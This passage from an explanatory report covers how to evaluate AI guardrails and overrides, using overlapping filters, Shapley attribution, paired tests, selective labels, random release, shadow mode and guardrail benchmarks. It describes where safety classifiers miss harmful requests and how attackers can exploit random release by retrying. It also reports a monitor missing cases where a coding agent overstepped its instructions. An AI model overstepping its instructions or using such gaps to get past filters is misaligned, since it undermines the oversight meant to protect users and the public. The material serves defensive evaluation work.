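Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of refusals does not measure harm prevented. In the realistic condition, the filter blocked 28–30% of requests, but successful attacks fell by only 9–20 percentage points compared with the same model without the filter. Most of the difference is presumably attacks that would have failed anyway. To measure prevented harm, an evaluator needs a run without the filter. Testing harmless requests is just as necessary, because a system that refuses everything can look perfectly safe. On one family of models, the setup with the best safety result also refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests.

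### When layers overlap

Suppose the filter in the worked example consists of two filters, A and B. Of the 60 harmful answers, A would stop 50 on its own and B would stop 45, but together they stop only 54. Both must therefore be able to stop the same 41 (50 + 45 − 54). Only A stops 9, only B stops 4, and 6 get past both.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that if layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of their miss rates. A misses 10 of 60 and B misses 15 of 60, so the product is 1/24, and only 2.5 harmful answers should get through. The actual number is 6, because the filters tend to miss the same requests. Real filters trained on similar data are likely to have the same problem, so an evaluator should test the layers together before multiplying their miss rates.

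The overlap also makes it unclear how much of the reduction in harmful answers to attribute to each filter. B stops 45 harmful answers if it runs first, but only 4 if it runs after A. Forecasting has the same problem. If marketing and sales both know about a promotion, whichever department adjusts the forecast first gets the credit for the improvement.

*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) adds guards one by one to a system that plans and writes research reports, and the order may have affected how much credit each guard got. The input guard, which checks the user's request, raised the rate of successful defence from 32.4% to 45.1%. The next guard, which checks the plan, raised it to 48.4%, and the later ones brought it to 53.7%. The researchers conclude that the input guard contributed the most. They may be right, but because it was added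 first, it got all the credit for cases that a later guard would also have caught. The researchers could check this by adding the guards in a different order.

### Removing one layer at a time

Another approach, called an ablation study, starts with the complete system and switches off one layer at a time. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) describes a design for such a study of software agents that act in company systems. Separate switches turn off layers such as the permission filter and the check for malformed actions, and a table lists how much each safety metric changes without each layer. The design excludes one layer because it is built into the database and has no switch. The paper leaves the full study for future work.

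In the example, removing only A lets through 9 more harmful answers, and removing only B lets through 4 more. These add up to 13, but the two filters together prevent 54, because either filter alone still catches the 41 they share. A manager who saw only the results of removing one filter at a time might decide that neither prevents many harmful answers and remove both. The evaluator should therefore also test the system with several layers off at once if they might back each other up.

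*Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* tests each layer only on the scenarios that layer is meant to handle. This saves work, but it can miss cases where a layer happens to catch failures that another layer was meant to handle.

### The Shapley average

When the order of the layers is arbitrary, an evaluator can average over all possible orders. The result is the *Shapley value*, which comes from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide a joint gain. If A comes first, it stops 50 harmful answers, and if it comes second it stops 54 − 45 = 9. Its Shapley value is the average:

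A: (50 + 9) ÷ 2 = 29.5

B: (45 + 4) ÷ 2 = 24.5

The values add up to 54, the total number of cases the filters stop. With two filters, each one's value is the number of cases only it catches plus half of the 41 that both catch.

For *k* layers, let *v*(*S*) be the benefit when only the set of layers *S* is on. The Shapley value of layer *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*k* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *k*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

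where the sum covers every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of layers in *S*. The last bracket is what layer *i* adds to that set, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before *i*.

Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, show that the problem arises in forecasting as well as with overlapping filters. Suppose a company predicts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, and the real figures are $1 and 10 units. Predicted revenue is $32 and actual revenue is $10, so the gap is $22. If analysts correct the price first, revenue falls by $16, and correcting the volume then removes another $6. In the reverse order, volume accounts for $12 and price for $10. Because the two errors multiply each other, analysts attribute the combined effect to whichever one they correct first. The Shapley values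 are $13 for price and $9 for volume.

The number of combinations doubles with each layer, so three layers have 8 and ten have 1,024. But Mei and Lin, who work in credit risk at a bank, point out that if every component's output is already saved, recombining the outputs takes only a second or two. Similarly, for filters that only block, the evaluator can run each one once on every request, save the verdicts, and calculate what any combination would have stopped. This doesn't work for layers that rewrite requests, because they change the next layer's input.

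*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses Shapley values to share credit among the parts of an AI agent, such as planning, reasoning, action and reflection. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that such methods measure what would happen in hypothetical reruns, whereas a component's contribution depends on what it did in the actual run.

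The order in which components act can also be a reason to share credit unequally. *FedMark-FM* (2026), a proposal for paying people who contribute to AI models, gives an example with three components. Two of them fetch documents and are worth 2 each alone and 3 together. The third is worth nothing alone but adds 3 when at least one of the others is present, so all three together are worth 6. The Shapley value gives each component 2. The paper's rule credits a joint gain to the component that acts last, so the third gets 3 and the others get 1.5 each. Both divisions add up to 6, and no experiment can show which is fairer.

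For most decisions about filters, the evaluator doesn't need to settle this, because each practical question has its own figure.

| What someone wants to know | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| How many harmful answers would it stop as the only filter? | 50 | 45 |
| How many did it stop in a system where A runs first? | 50 | 4 |
| How many more would get through without it? | 9 | 4 |
| What is its share if order is ignored? | 29.5 | 24.5 |

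Someone who wants to drop a filter to save money needs the third row and the number of correct answers that the filter blocks. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or a budget, but it can mislead someone deciding what to remove. B's Shapley value is 24.5, yet removing B would let only 4 more harmful answers through.

### Paired tests

These differences come from a limited number of requests, so some could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for comparing test results, notes that one model's results can vary between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

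The best defence is to give both configurations the same requests and compare the results one request at a time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the statistics. For each of *n* questions, let *d* be the score with the layer minus the score without it. The average of *d* is the estimated effect, and its standard error is

SE = √(variance of *d* ÷ *n*).

A 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the evaluator repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Pairing helps because some questions are hard for both configurations, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty.

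In the worked example, the filter and fallback lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Suppose they made 50 correct answers wrong and corrected 10 wrong ones. The precision of the estimated drop depends heavily on how the evaluator ran the test.

| Test design | 95% interval for the change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different set of 10,000 questions for each configuration | −1.24 to +0.44 points |
| The same questions, with the model answering them anew | −0.86 to +0.06 points |
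| The same questions and the same saved answers | −0.55 to −0.25 points |

The second row assumes that 5% of the unflagged answers change between runs, equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Only the third design shows clearly that the filter reduces accuracy. To get the same precision with separate sets of questions, the evaluator would need about 30 times as many questions.

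In the third design, the evaluator lets the model answer every request, saves the answers, and then applies the filter, so any answer the filter doesn't flag is the same with and without it. This is not always possible. If a filter interrupts an agent mid-task, for example, the rest of the task may go differently, and the evaluator has to run the task again from the start.

Repeated sampling helps in such cases. If each configuration answers every question four times and the evaluator averages the four scores for each question, the second interval in the table narrows to about −0.7 to −0.1 points. Repeated sampling cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example of a single model on questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.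 Miller advises against making the model less random just for the test, because this changes its behaviour and can increase the error.

A hundred harmful prompts made by wording ten requests in ten different ways provide much less evidence than a hundred separate requests. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the usual one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the standard errors from typical testing software were 40–60% too small. As a check, its own method compares two samples from the same model, and if the test finds a difference, something is wrong with the test.

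The safety results in the worked example are less certain than the accuracy results because they rest on only 60 harmful answers. The filter stopped 54 of them, or 90%, with a 95% interval of roughly 80% to 95%. The evidence that A is better than B is weaker still. A caught 9 requests that B missed, and B caught 4 that A missed. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 27% of the time, so the figures of 29.5 and 24.5 don't establish which is better.

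Testing many configurations also raises the chance of a false positive. Three layers give 8 configurations and 28 pairs. If no layer had any effect, a test with the usual 5% error rate would still find a difference in one or two of those pairs on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. The same calculation works for several configurations of one guarded system. In a test of six models on 1,497 shared questions, claims that one model ranked above another held up only after both pairing and this correction.

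## How can one learn what would have happened without the override?

Layer-by-layer scoring requires known correct answers, which live traffic doesn't provide. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and an AI provider has the same problem with a request it blocked. Ordinary records don't include the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened without the override.

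### Selective labels

Courts have this problem with bail because they learn whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person. Lakkaraju and colleagues explain this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The labels are the outcomes, and they are selective because earlier decisions determine which ones anyone sees. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that detention removes the outcomes that a risk score should predict.

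Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Sixty come to court with relatives who promise to get them to their hearings, and the judge releases them. Six of the 60 (10%) fail to return. Of the 40 whom the judge detains, 16 (40%) would have failed to return. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants will predict a 10% risk for everyone with this file, so the judge's 40 detentions will look like mistakes. If the court then follows the algorithm and releases all 100, it will expect 10 to miss their hearings, but 22 will. The files don't mention the relatives, so no analysis of the files can correct the error.

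Retraining on such records does not help. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model accepts only one type of case, and all the accepted cases turn out well. Retraining on them reinforces the model's existing rule, regardless of how the rejected cases would have turned out.

Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If a hospital gives the definitive test only to patients a first test flags, it never finds the patients the first test missed, so the first test appears to catch every case.

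*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only if someone accepts the case. Guardrails produce both kinds. An expert can often tell whether a blocked answer contained working instructions for a weapon by reading it. But the user never receives the answer, so nobody can observe what they would have done with it.

### How wide the uncertainty is

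Without further evidence, one can only give a range. Suppose a system receives 100,000 requests and blocks 5,000. Of the 95,000 it answers, 190 (0.2%) are harmful. The total number of harmful requests could be anything from 190, if none of the blocked requests were harmful, to 5,190, if all of them were.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow such a range by assuming a limit on how far the missing outcomes differ from the observed ones. If blocked requests are at most 20 times as likely to be harmful as answered ones, at most 4% of them, or 200, are harmful, and the total is at most 390. The range is only as believable as this assumption, and the figure of 20 is arbitrary. With a good filter, the true ratio might well be higher.

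Collecting some of the missing outcomes is better, and some are more useful than others. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which calculates ranges for the average loss in the worst cases, ranks possible new observations by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

### Zalando cancels its managers' discounts

A company that can tolerate some mistakes can cancel a random share of its overrides and observe the results. The online fashion retailer Zalando did this twice, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

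Each week, Zalando's algorithm sets a discount of 0–70% for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in part of the range can override it, but only to lower the price. Their overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. The managers may know about a new trend before it appears in the sales data, but they always propose the same discount for every country, and a discount that suits Germany may be too generous for Italy.

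Before the experiments, the team used the company's forecasting tools to predict the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The first experiment included only the half of the overrides with the worst predictions, to limit the risk to the business. The second covered the whole range of products and blocked both good and bad overrides.

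The team randomised clusters of similar products rather than single products. Otherwise, a customer put off by the higher price of one boot might have bought a similar boot from the comparison group, which would have distorted both groups' sales. In the first experiment, 124,923 combinations of product and country formed 5,593 clusters. The team sorted these into sets of 32 with similar revenue and blocked the overrides in half of each set. The managers didn't know about the experiment, so they kept proposing discounts as usual. The second experiment randomised clusters within each country and covered about five million combinations.

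The estimated effect is the change in the blocked group minus the change in the comparison group over the same period:

effect = (blocked after − blocked before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 | about 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Duration | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on price | +30% | +14% |
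| Effect on number of sales | −65% | −39% |
| Effect on revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit | +237% | −13%, not clearly different from zero |

The last column shows the effects for products that had an override. Across the whole range, profit was 3.6% lower with blocking, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The 237% is relative to a small and probably negative number. With the overrides in place, half of the products in the first experiment made a profit and the other half made a loss. If the half with the worst predictions made the loss, which seems likely, the products as a group were losing money, and blocking turned every €100 of loss into about €137 of profit.

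The second experiment found no clear average effect on profit, but the 95% interval runs from −29% to +4%, so blocking every override may have been quite costly. The effect also differed between good and bad overrides. For the half predicted to do better, blocking cut profit by 32% (interval −54% to −11%). For the other half, it raised profit by 10.5%, but the interval runs from −9% to +30%. The company could therefore predict, at least roughly, which overrides were worth keeping before it knew how they turned out. In the first experiment too, blocking helped much less for overrides that were predicted to do less badly.

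The two experiments don't fully agree. The worse half of the overrides in the second experiment should resemble the whole sample of the first, yet the gain shrank from 237% to an uncertain 10.5%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the unclear result to lower statistical power, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the interval's upper end is 30%, far below 237%. Part of the gap arises because the two percentages have different bases. The overrides also seem to have changed. Blocking them raised prices only half as much the second time, so managers had presumably been cutting prices more during the first experiment.

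The experiment also lasted only two weeks, which is a short time in fashion. Blocking left many more clothes unsold, and the experiment can't show what the company later lost by clearing them.

### Vetoes at a car-parts retailer

A longer experiment was run at an American car parts retailer. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from each shop, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. Ordinary records could not show whether the buyers were right, because a part removed from the shelf can't sell. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others for 12 months. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

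Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for new products in their growth stage. New parts have little sales history for the software to use, while buyers hear about early demand from suppliers, who sell to car dealers during the warranty period. The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products.

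In the spare-parts experiment mentioned earlier, merchants' overrides increased profit by 4.92%. Those merchants corrected a forecast before the software used it, whereas these buyers vetoed the software's final recommendation. Perhaps information from people is more useful at the earlier stage, but two experiments are too few to tell.

### Officers who disagree

Where nobody will allow an experiment, differences between decision-makers can sometimes replace one. Suppose a parole office assigns cases to officers at random. One officer raises the supervision level for 30% of parolees and another for 10%, and 58% of the first officer's parolees reoffend compared with 60% of the second's. The two caseloads started out alike, so

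effect of an override = difference in reoffending ÷ difference in override rate = −2 points ÷ 20 points = −0.10.

Raising the level thus lowers the chance of reoffending by 10 percentage points for people whose level only the stricter officer would raise. The calculation assumes that the officers differ in no other way that affects reoffending. If the stricter officer is also better at finding people jobs, the calculation will attribute the effect of those jobs to the overrides. It also assumes that the stricter officer would raise the level for everyone the other officer would.

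Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences to compare algorithms with judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100. A researcher can let the algorithm choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. The outcomes of the remaining 70 are already on record, so the researcher can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judge's 70 without guessing any. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) stresses that this approach relies on cases where people disagree. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, nobody learns what would have happened if those defendants had been released.

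A study of parole in Georgia shows that this design can easily go wrong. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 people whose risk scores were next to a threshold between supervision levels. Officers had raised the recommended level for 1,254 of them and lowered it for 941. Within three years, police had arrested 55% of those whose level was raised for a new offence, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm. After various statistical adjustments, raised levels were associated with a reoffending rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, and lowered levels were associated with no clear change.

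Assamidanov and Powell present the effect as causal, citing the random assignment of officers. But their main regression compares people whose level officers changed with people whose level they left alone. The officers chose whose level to change, and the regression does not use the officer's identity. People with raised levels had more convictions for violence but fewer past drug arrests (1.26 on average compared with 1.89), and were about a year older.

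The researchers argue that officers pick riskier people for stricter supervision, so the true benefit should be even larger than the estimate. That would follow if these people were riskier on the study's measure, any new arrest. But they may have been likely to commit a rare serious crime and unlikely to commit a common minor one. In the federal probation data, the people officers moved up had below-average arrest rates. The lowest Georgia estimate, 5.2 points, is also flawed because it adjusts for supervision activities, which the override itself can change. The study is therefore weak evidence that the overrides prevented crime. To use the random assignment, the researchers would have to compare the whole caseloads of strict and lenient officers.

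Guardrails rarely provide this kind of variation, because one classifier usually applies the same threshold to everyone. The nearest equivalent is a change in the threshold, after which the system answers some requests it would have blocked before. But the users may change too, because a looser biology filter will attract biologists.

### Letting a few blocked cases through

An organisation can learn what would have happened without the override by letting through a small random share of flagged cases, a method called *random release*. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payment company Stripe used it to evaluate its fraud filter. In the simplest version, the filter blocks payments with a risk score above 50, except for a random 5% that it lets through. If the real cardholder later disputes one of these payments, it was fraud.

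Each released case stands for the similar cases that stayed blocked. If case *i* had a release probability *pᵢ*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, then

estimated number of harmful cases = sum of *yᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ* over the released cases.

This works because a harmful case with a 2% chance of release has a 2% chance of adding 50 to the total, so it adds 1 on average.

Take the 5,000 blocked requests from before and release 2% of them, or 100. Seven turn out to be harmful. Each has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, so the estimate is 350 harmful requests and 4,650 false positives. With so few harmful cases, the uncertainty is large. For a share *h* among *n* released cases, a suitable 95% interval (Wilson's) is

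[*h* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* √(*h*(1 − *h*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *h* = 0.07 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from 3.4% to 13.7%, or about 170 to 690 of the 5,000 requests. That is much narrower than the original range of 0 to 5,000, and it may be enough for a decision. At 7%, blocking these requests is worthwhile on average if a miss is at least about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (93 ÷ 7). Across the interval, this break-even point ranges from about 6 to 28 times. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad can therefore keep the filter without collecting more data.

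Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many releases, which would deliver about 28 harmful answers instead of seven. Stripe limited the harm by releasing many payments just above the threshold, where the model was least certain, and very few with the highest scores. But this gives the rare releases very large weights. Suppose 4,000 of the blocked requests are borderline and 1,000 have high scores. The company releases 5% of the borderline requests and finds 4 harmful, which represent an estimated 80. It releases 0.5% of the others, or five requests, and finds 2 harmful, which represent an estimated 400. The estimated total is 480, but one harmful request more or fewer among those five would change it by 200. Manapat reports that Stripe's accuracy figures fluctuated because a single payment could have a weight of 10,000.

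If the company saves every score and release probability, it can also calculate how a new threshold of 62 would have performed without trying it on customers. It can then retrain the filter on the weighted cases. Manapat describes a model that performed much worse than its predecessor from a year earlier because the predecessor had blocked most of the fraud, which kept it out of the training data.

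### Where release is too dangerous

A company loses at most the value of each fraudulent payment it deliberately lets through, so it can set a monthly budget for these losses. The possible harm from letting through help with biological weapons has no such limit. Releasing 2% of the responses that a filter flags for this might do no harm for years and then contribute to a catastrophe, and a better estimate of the filter's false positive rate isn't worth that risk.

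Attackers can increase the danger by trying repeatedly. If each blocked attempt has its own 2% chance of release, someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Manapat recommends making one random draw for the whole session because repeated attempts by one person are not independent evidence. For an AI provider, this also improves security, although a determined attacker can open more accounts.

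Random release is most suitable where a mistake does little harm and is easy to see, such as when a filter interrupts ordinary debugging. Even then, the provider would learn less than Stripe does, because harmful answers have no equivalent of a cardholder's dispute. The provider may see what the user asks next, but seldom what they do with the information. No AI developer appears to have published results from random release.

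Giving an unfiltered model only to trusted people, as Anthropic does for selected biology researchers, is safer. Their work can show how much the filter hinders honest experts. But because Anthropic chose them for their trustworthiness, their work reveals little about how many dangerous requests from the general public the filter stops.

### Shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, a company runs a rule layer on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. Stripe offers a simple form of this. Businesses that have not yet turned on its control against free-trial abuse can see which payments the control would have blocked.

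Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's weapons classifiers in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges (50 in every 100,000). Even if every flag was wrong, the system would have blocked only about 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But the flag rate alone can't show how many flagged exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful exchanges went unflagged. To estimate those numbers, someone has to read samples of both flagged and unflagged exchanges.

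Shadow mode lets through everything the new layer would have stopped, so its release rate is 100%. For a dangerous subject, that is acceptable only if an older guardrail is still working. The outcomes of whatever the older guardrail blocks then stay unknown, so the selective-labels problem returns for those cases. Shadow mode also does not show how people respond to a block, such as by rewording a request or giving up on the product.

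### Replay

An evaluator can also run recorded requests or actions through a guardrail in a closed test environment. This suits software agents, because running a command on a test copy of a database can show whether it would have deleted the real one.

Anthropic used recorded actions to test auto mode, a feature of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and that people who see too many such questions stop reading them. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), the first stage of the classifier had a false positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 real actions, and the full system reduced this to 0.4%. The summary also reports that the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.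 With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Judging one recorded action does not show what the agent would have done next. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue after a block, or asks the user. A false positive may therefore delay the task by a few seconds or ruin it. To find out which, an evaluator has to restore the files as they were just before the block and let the agent finish the task twice, once with the block and once without. The comparison is only as accurate as the copy of the environment, which is difficult to reproduce when the agent depends on live websites or other people's replies.

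Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and analysed real sessions. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. The study compares two rule layers, a classifier and a person clicking "approve", so it does not show how much damage the agent would have done with neither.

### Expert grading of saved outputs

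When a filter blocks a finished answer, the provider can save the base output and ask experts whether it would have been dangerous. If the filter stopped the request before the model ran, the provider can generate the answer privately and grade it. Both methods can be used even for subjects where the answer must not be released, because the user receives nothing, as long as the provider can keep the text secure.

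Medical researchers have tried something similar with predictions of neurological recovery, where a treatment decision can mean that nobody ever observes whether a patient would have recovered. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), they evaluate predictions against what happened when the outcome is certain, and against experts' guesses, which they call imperfect but clinically meaningful, when it is not. Keeping the two groups apart lets readers see how much of a result depends on opinion.

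Small grading errors matter a great deal when harmful cases are rare. Suppose 7% of blocked answers are truly harmful, and experts recognise 90% of these but also wrongly condemn 5% of the harmless ones. They will label 0.07 × 90% + 0.93 × 5% = 11% of the answers harmful, which overstates the filter's usefulness by more than half. If the evaluator slips in some answers whose status is already known, the graders' error rates can be measured and the result corrected:

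true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (10.95 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 7%.

The graders should not know which answers the filter flagged, because knowing may sway them. They should also grade some answers that the filter let through, since its misses can only be found among those.

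## How often do guardrails stop the wrong requests?

Random release and expert grading can show whether a particular flag was right, but outsiders seldom see the results. They mostly rely on tests with labelled prompts and developers' brief statements about live traffic. Both are easy to misread, because a guardrail's errors depend on the threshold the developer sets and on how many of the requests are harmful.

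### Thresholds and base rates

A typical guardrail gives each request a score and flags everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. The table shows this trade-off for an imaginary classifier that screens a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Each group's scores form a bell curve, and the average score for harmful requests is three standard deviations higher than for harmless ones.

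| Setting | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 199,800 (20%) | 985 | 15 | 99.5% |
| Strict | 29,970 (3%) | 868 | 132 | 97% |
| Loose | 9,990 (1%) | 750 | 250 | 93% |
| Very loose | 999 (0.1%) | 464 | 536 | 68% |

At the loose setting, the classifier catches three-quarters of the harmful requests and flags only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet 9,990 of its 10,740 flags are false, because the traffic contains 999 harmless requests for every harmful one. If half of the requests were harmful, only about 1% of the classifier's flags at this setting would be false. The share of requests that are harmful is called the *base rate*, and the share of flags that are correct means little without it.

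The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on conversations on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges there. Of these conversations, 1,197 counted as high risk, and all but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. So even a very rare flag can be wrong nearly every time if almost no users are trying to build a weapon. But the 62 transcripts can't show how many dangerous conversations went unflagged.

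Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust. Pospisil (2026), in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering*, complains that language models used as classifiers often return only a label, and that nobody has much reason to trust the confidence they state. The model also has no way of knowing whether harm is common or rare in the traffic it receives. Pospisil's remedy is to feed the label into a simple statistical model fitted to local data:

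probability of harm = σ(α + β × label),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, α adjusts for the base rate, and β is the weight of the label. A single yes-or-no label can produce only two probabilities, so finer control requires other inputs, such as the history of the account.

### Fourteen guardrails on the same prompts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 freely available guardrails on 79,331 prompts about subjects such as violence, hate speech and self-harm. They ranked the guardrails by recall, the share of unsafe prompts caught, because they consider missing an unsafe prompt worse than flagging a safe one. Qwen Guard had the highest recall, at 84%.

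The ranking changes when false positives are included. The paper's main results don't list false positive rates, but these can be calculated from the precision (the share of flags that were right), the recall and the share of prompts that were unsafe (54.7%).

| Guardrail | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77% | 31% |
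| PoliteGuard | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 47% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | 45% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 25% | 7% |

(A chart in the paper implies higher false positive rates for most of these guardrails. The rates here agree with its published accuracy scores, and the chart does not.)

Qwen Guard appears twice because it uses three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have dropped from first place to tenth. This choice acts as a threshold, and ranking by recall favors guardrails that flag prompts at a low threshold. With "controversial" counted as safe, Qwen Guard would still catch more unsafe prompts than ShieldGemma and flag fewer safe ones, so it would be the better guardrail of the two. PoliteGuard has respectable recall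 but barely distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones.

The paper reports a slightly positive correlation (0.21) between guardrail size and performance, although it calls the correlation inverse and concludes that larger guardrails aren't safer. The correlation is far from statistically significant, so 14 models are too few to establish much either way. Performance differed more clearly by subject, with the average guardrail catching 78% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm but only 43% of the threats.

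Qwen Guard's false positive rate of 46% was measured on safe prompts from a single dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of snippets of web text with automatic toxicity scores, so it doesn't mean that Qwen Guard would stop nearly half of ordinary requests. Harsh and colleagues called a snippet unsafe if its score was above 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of all the prompts would count as unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.5% would. About two-thirds of the test set therefore scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where reasonable people may disagree about the label. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers Qwen Guard's precision from 97% to 34%, even though its verdicts stay the same.

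Toxicity is also a poor measure of danger in a chatbot, since a crude insult may be harmless. A polite question may be dangerous even when the user means no harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of someone asking about the right dose of a drug, where a bad answer could cause harm.

### What a test set of harmful prompts leaves out

The other three datasets that Harsh and colleagues used contain only unsafe prompts. On one of them, HarmBench, the five guardrails with the highest overall recall caught 99–100% of the prompts, but a program that flagged every prompt would catch them all. Precision is also meaningless on such a set, because every flagged prompt is unsafe.

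Harmful prompts still help evaluators find gaps in a guardrail. On StrongREJECT, another of the sets, Qwen Guard caught only 55% of the 154 prompts, while the next four guardrails in the ranking caught all of them. But to measure how often a guardrail stops the wrong requests, an evaluator needs harmless prompts, preferably including some that resemble harmful ones.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used both kinds. The firm ran guardrails on 7,232 prompts from three datasets. Its partner in the test was the chipmaker NVIDIA, which made some of the guardrails. ToxicChat has 5,083 real prompts from users of a public chatbot, roughly 7% of them toxic. WildGuardTest has 1,699 prompts, some written by people and some by machine. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill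 a frozen computer program.

The headline score is the average F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. A guardrail that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 83% on XSTest, where 44% of the prompts are unsafe. With the same error rates, its F1 would be about 51% on ToxicChat, where a smaller share is unsafe. Artificial Analysis is therefore right to report recall and specificity (the share of safe prompts that the guardrail allows) separately. It found that some guardrails catch more unsafe prompts but also block more harmless ones, and it declined to name a single best model for every product.

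Both comparisons tested prompts alone, but in many products the guardrail also receives documents that a search tool has added to the request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Unsafe?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrail models by adding harmless documents to the text they were judging. This changed about 11% of verdicts on requests and about 8% of verdicts on answers. If harmless documents shouldn't affect the verdict, the guardrail was wrong either before or after each change. A false positive rate measured on prompts alone may therefore be far from the rate in a product that adds documents.

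### The biology retuning of Fable 5

Live traffic avoids the problem of artificial prompts, but it is unlabeled. Anthropic's retuning of Fable 5's biology classifier illustrates what an outsider can and can't learn from live traffic.

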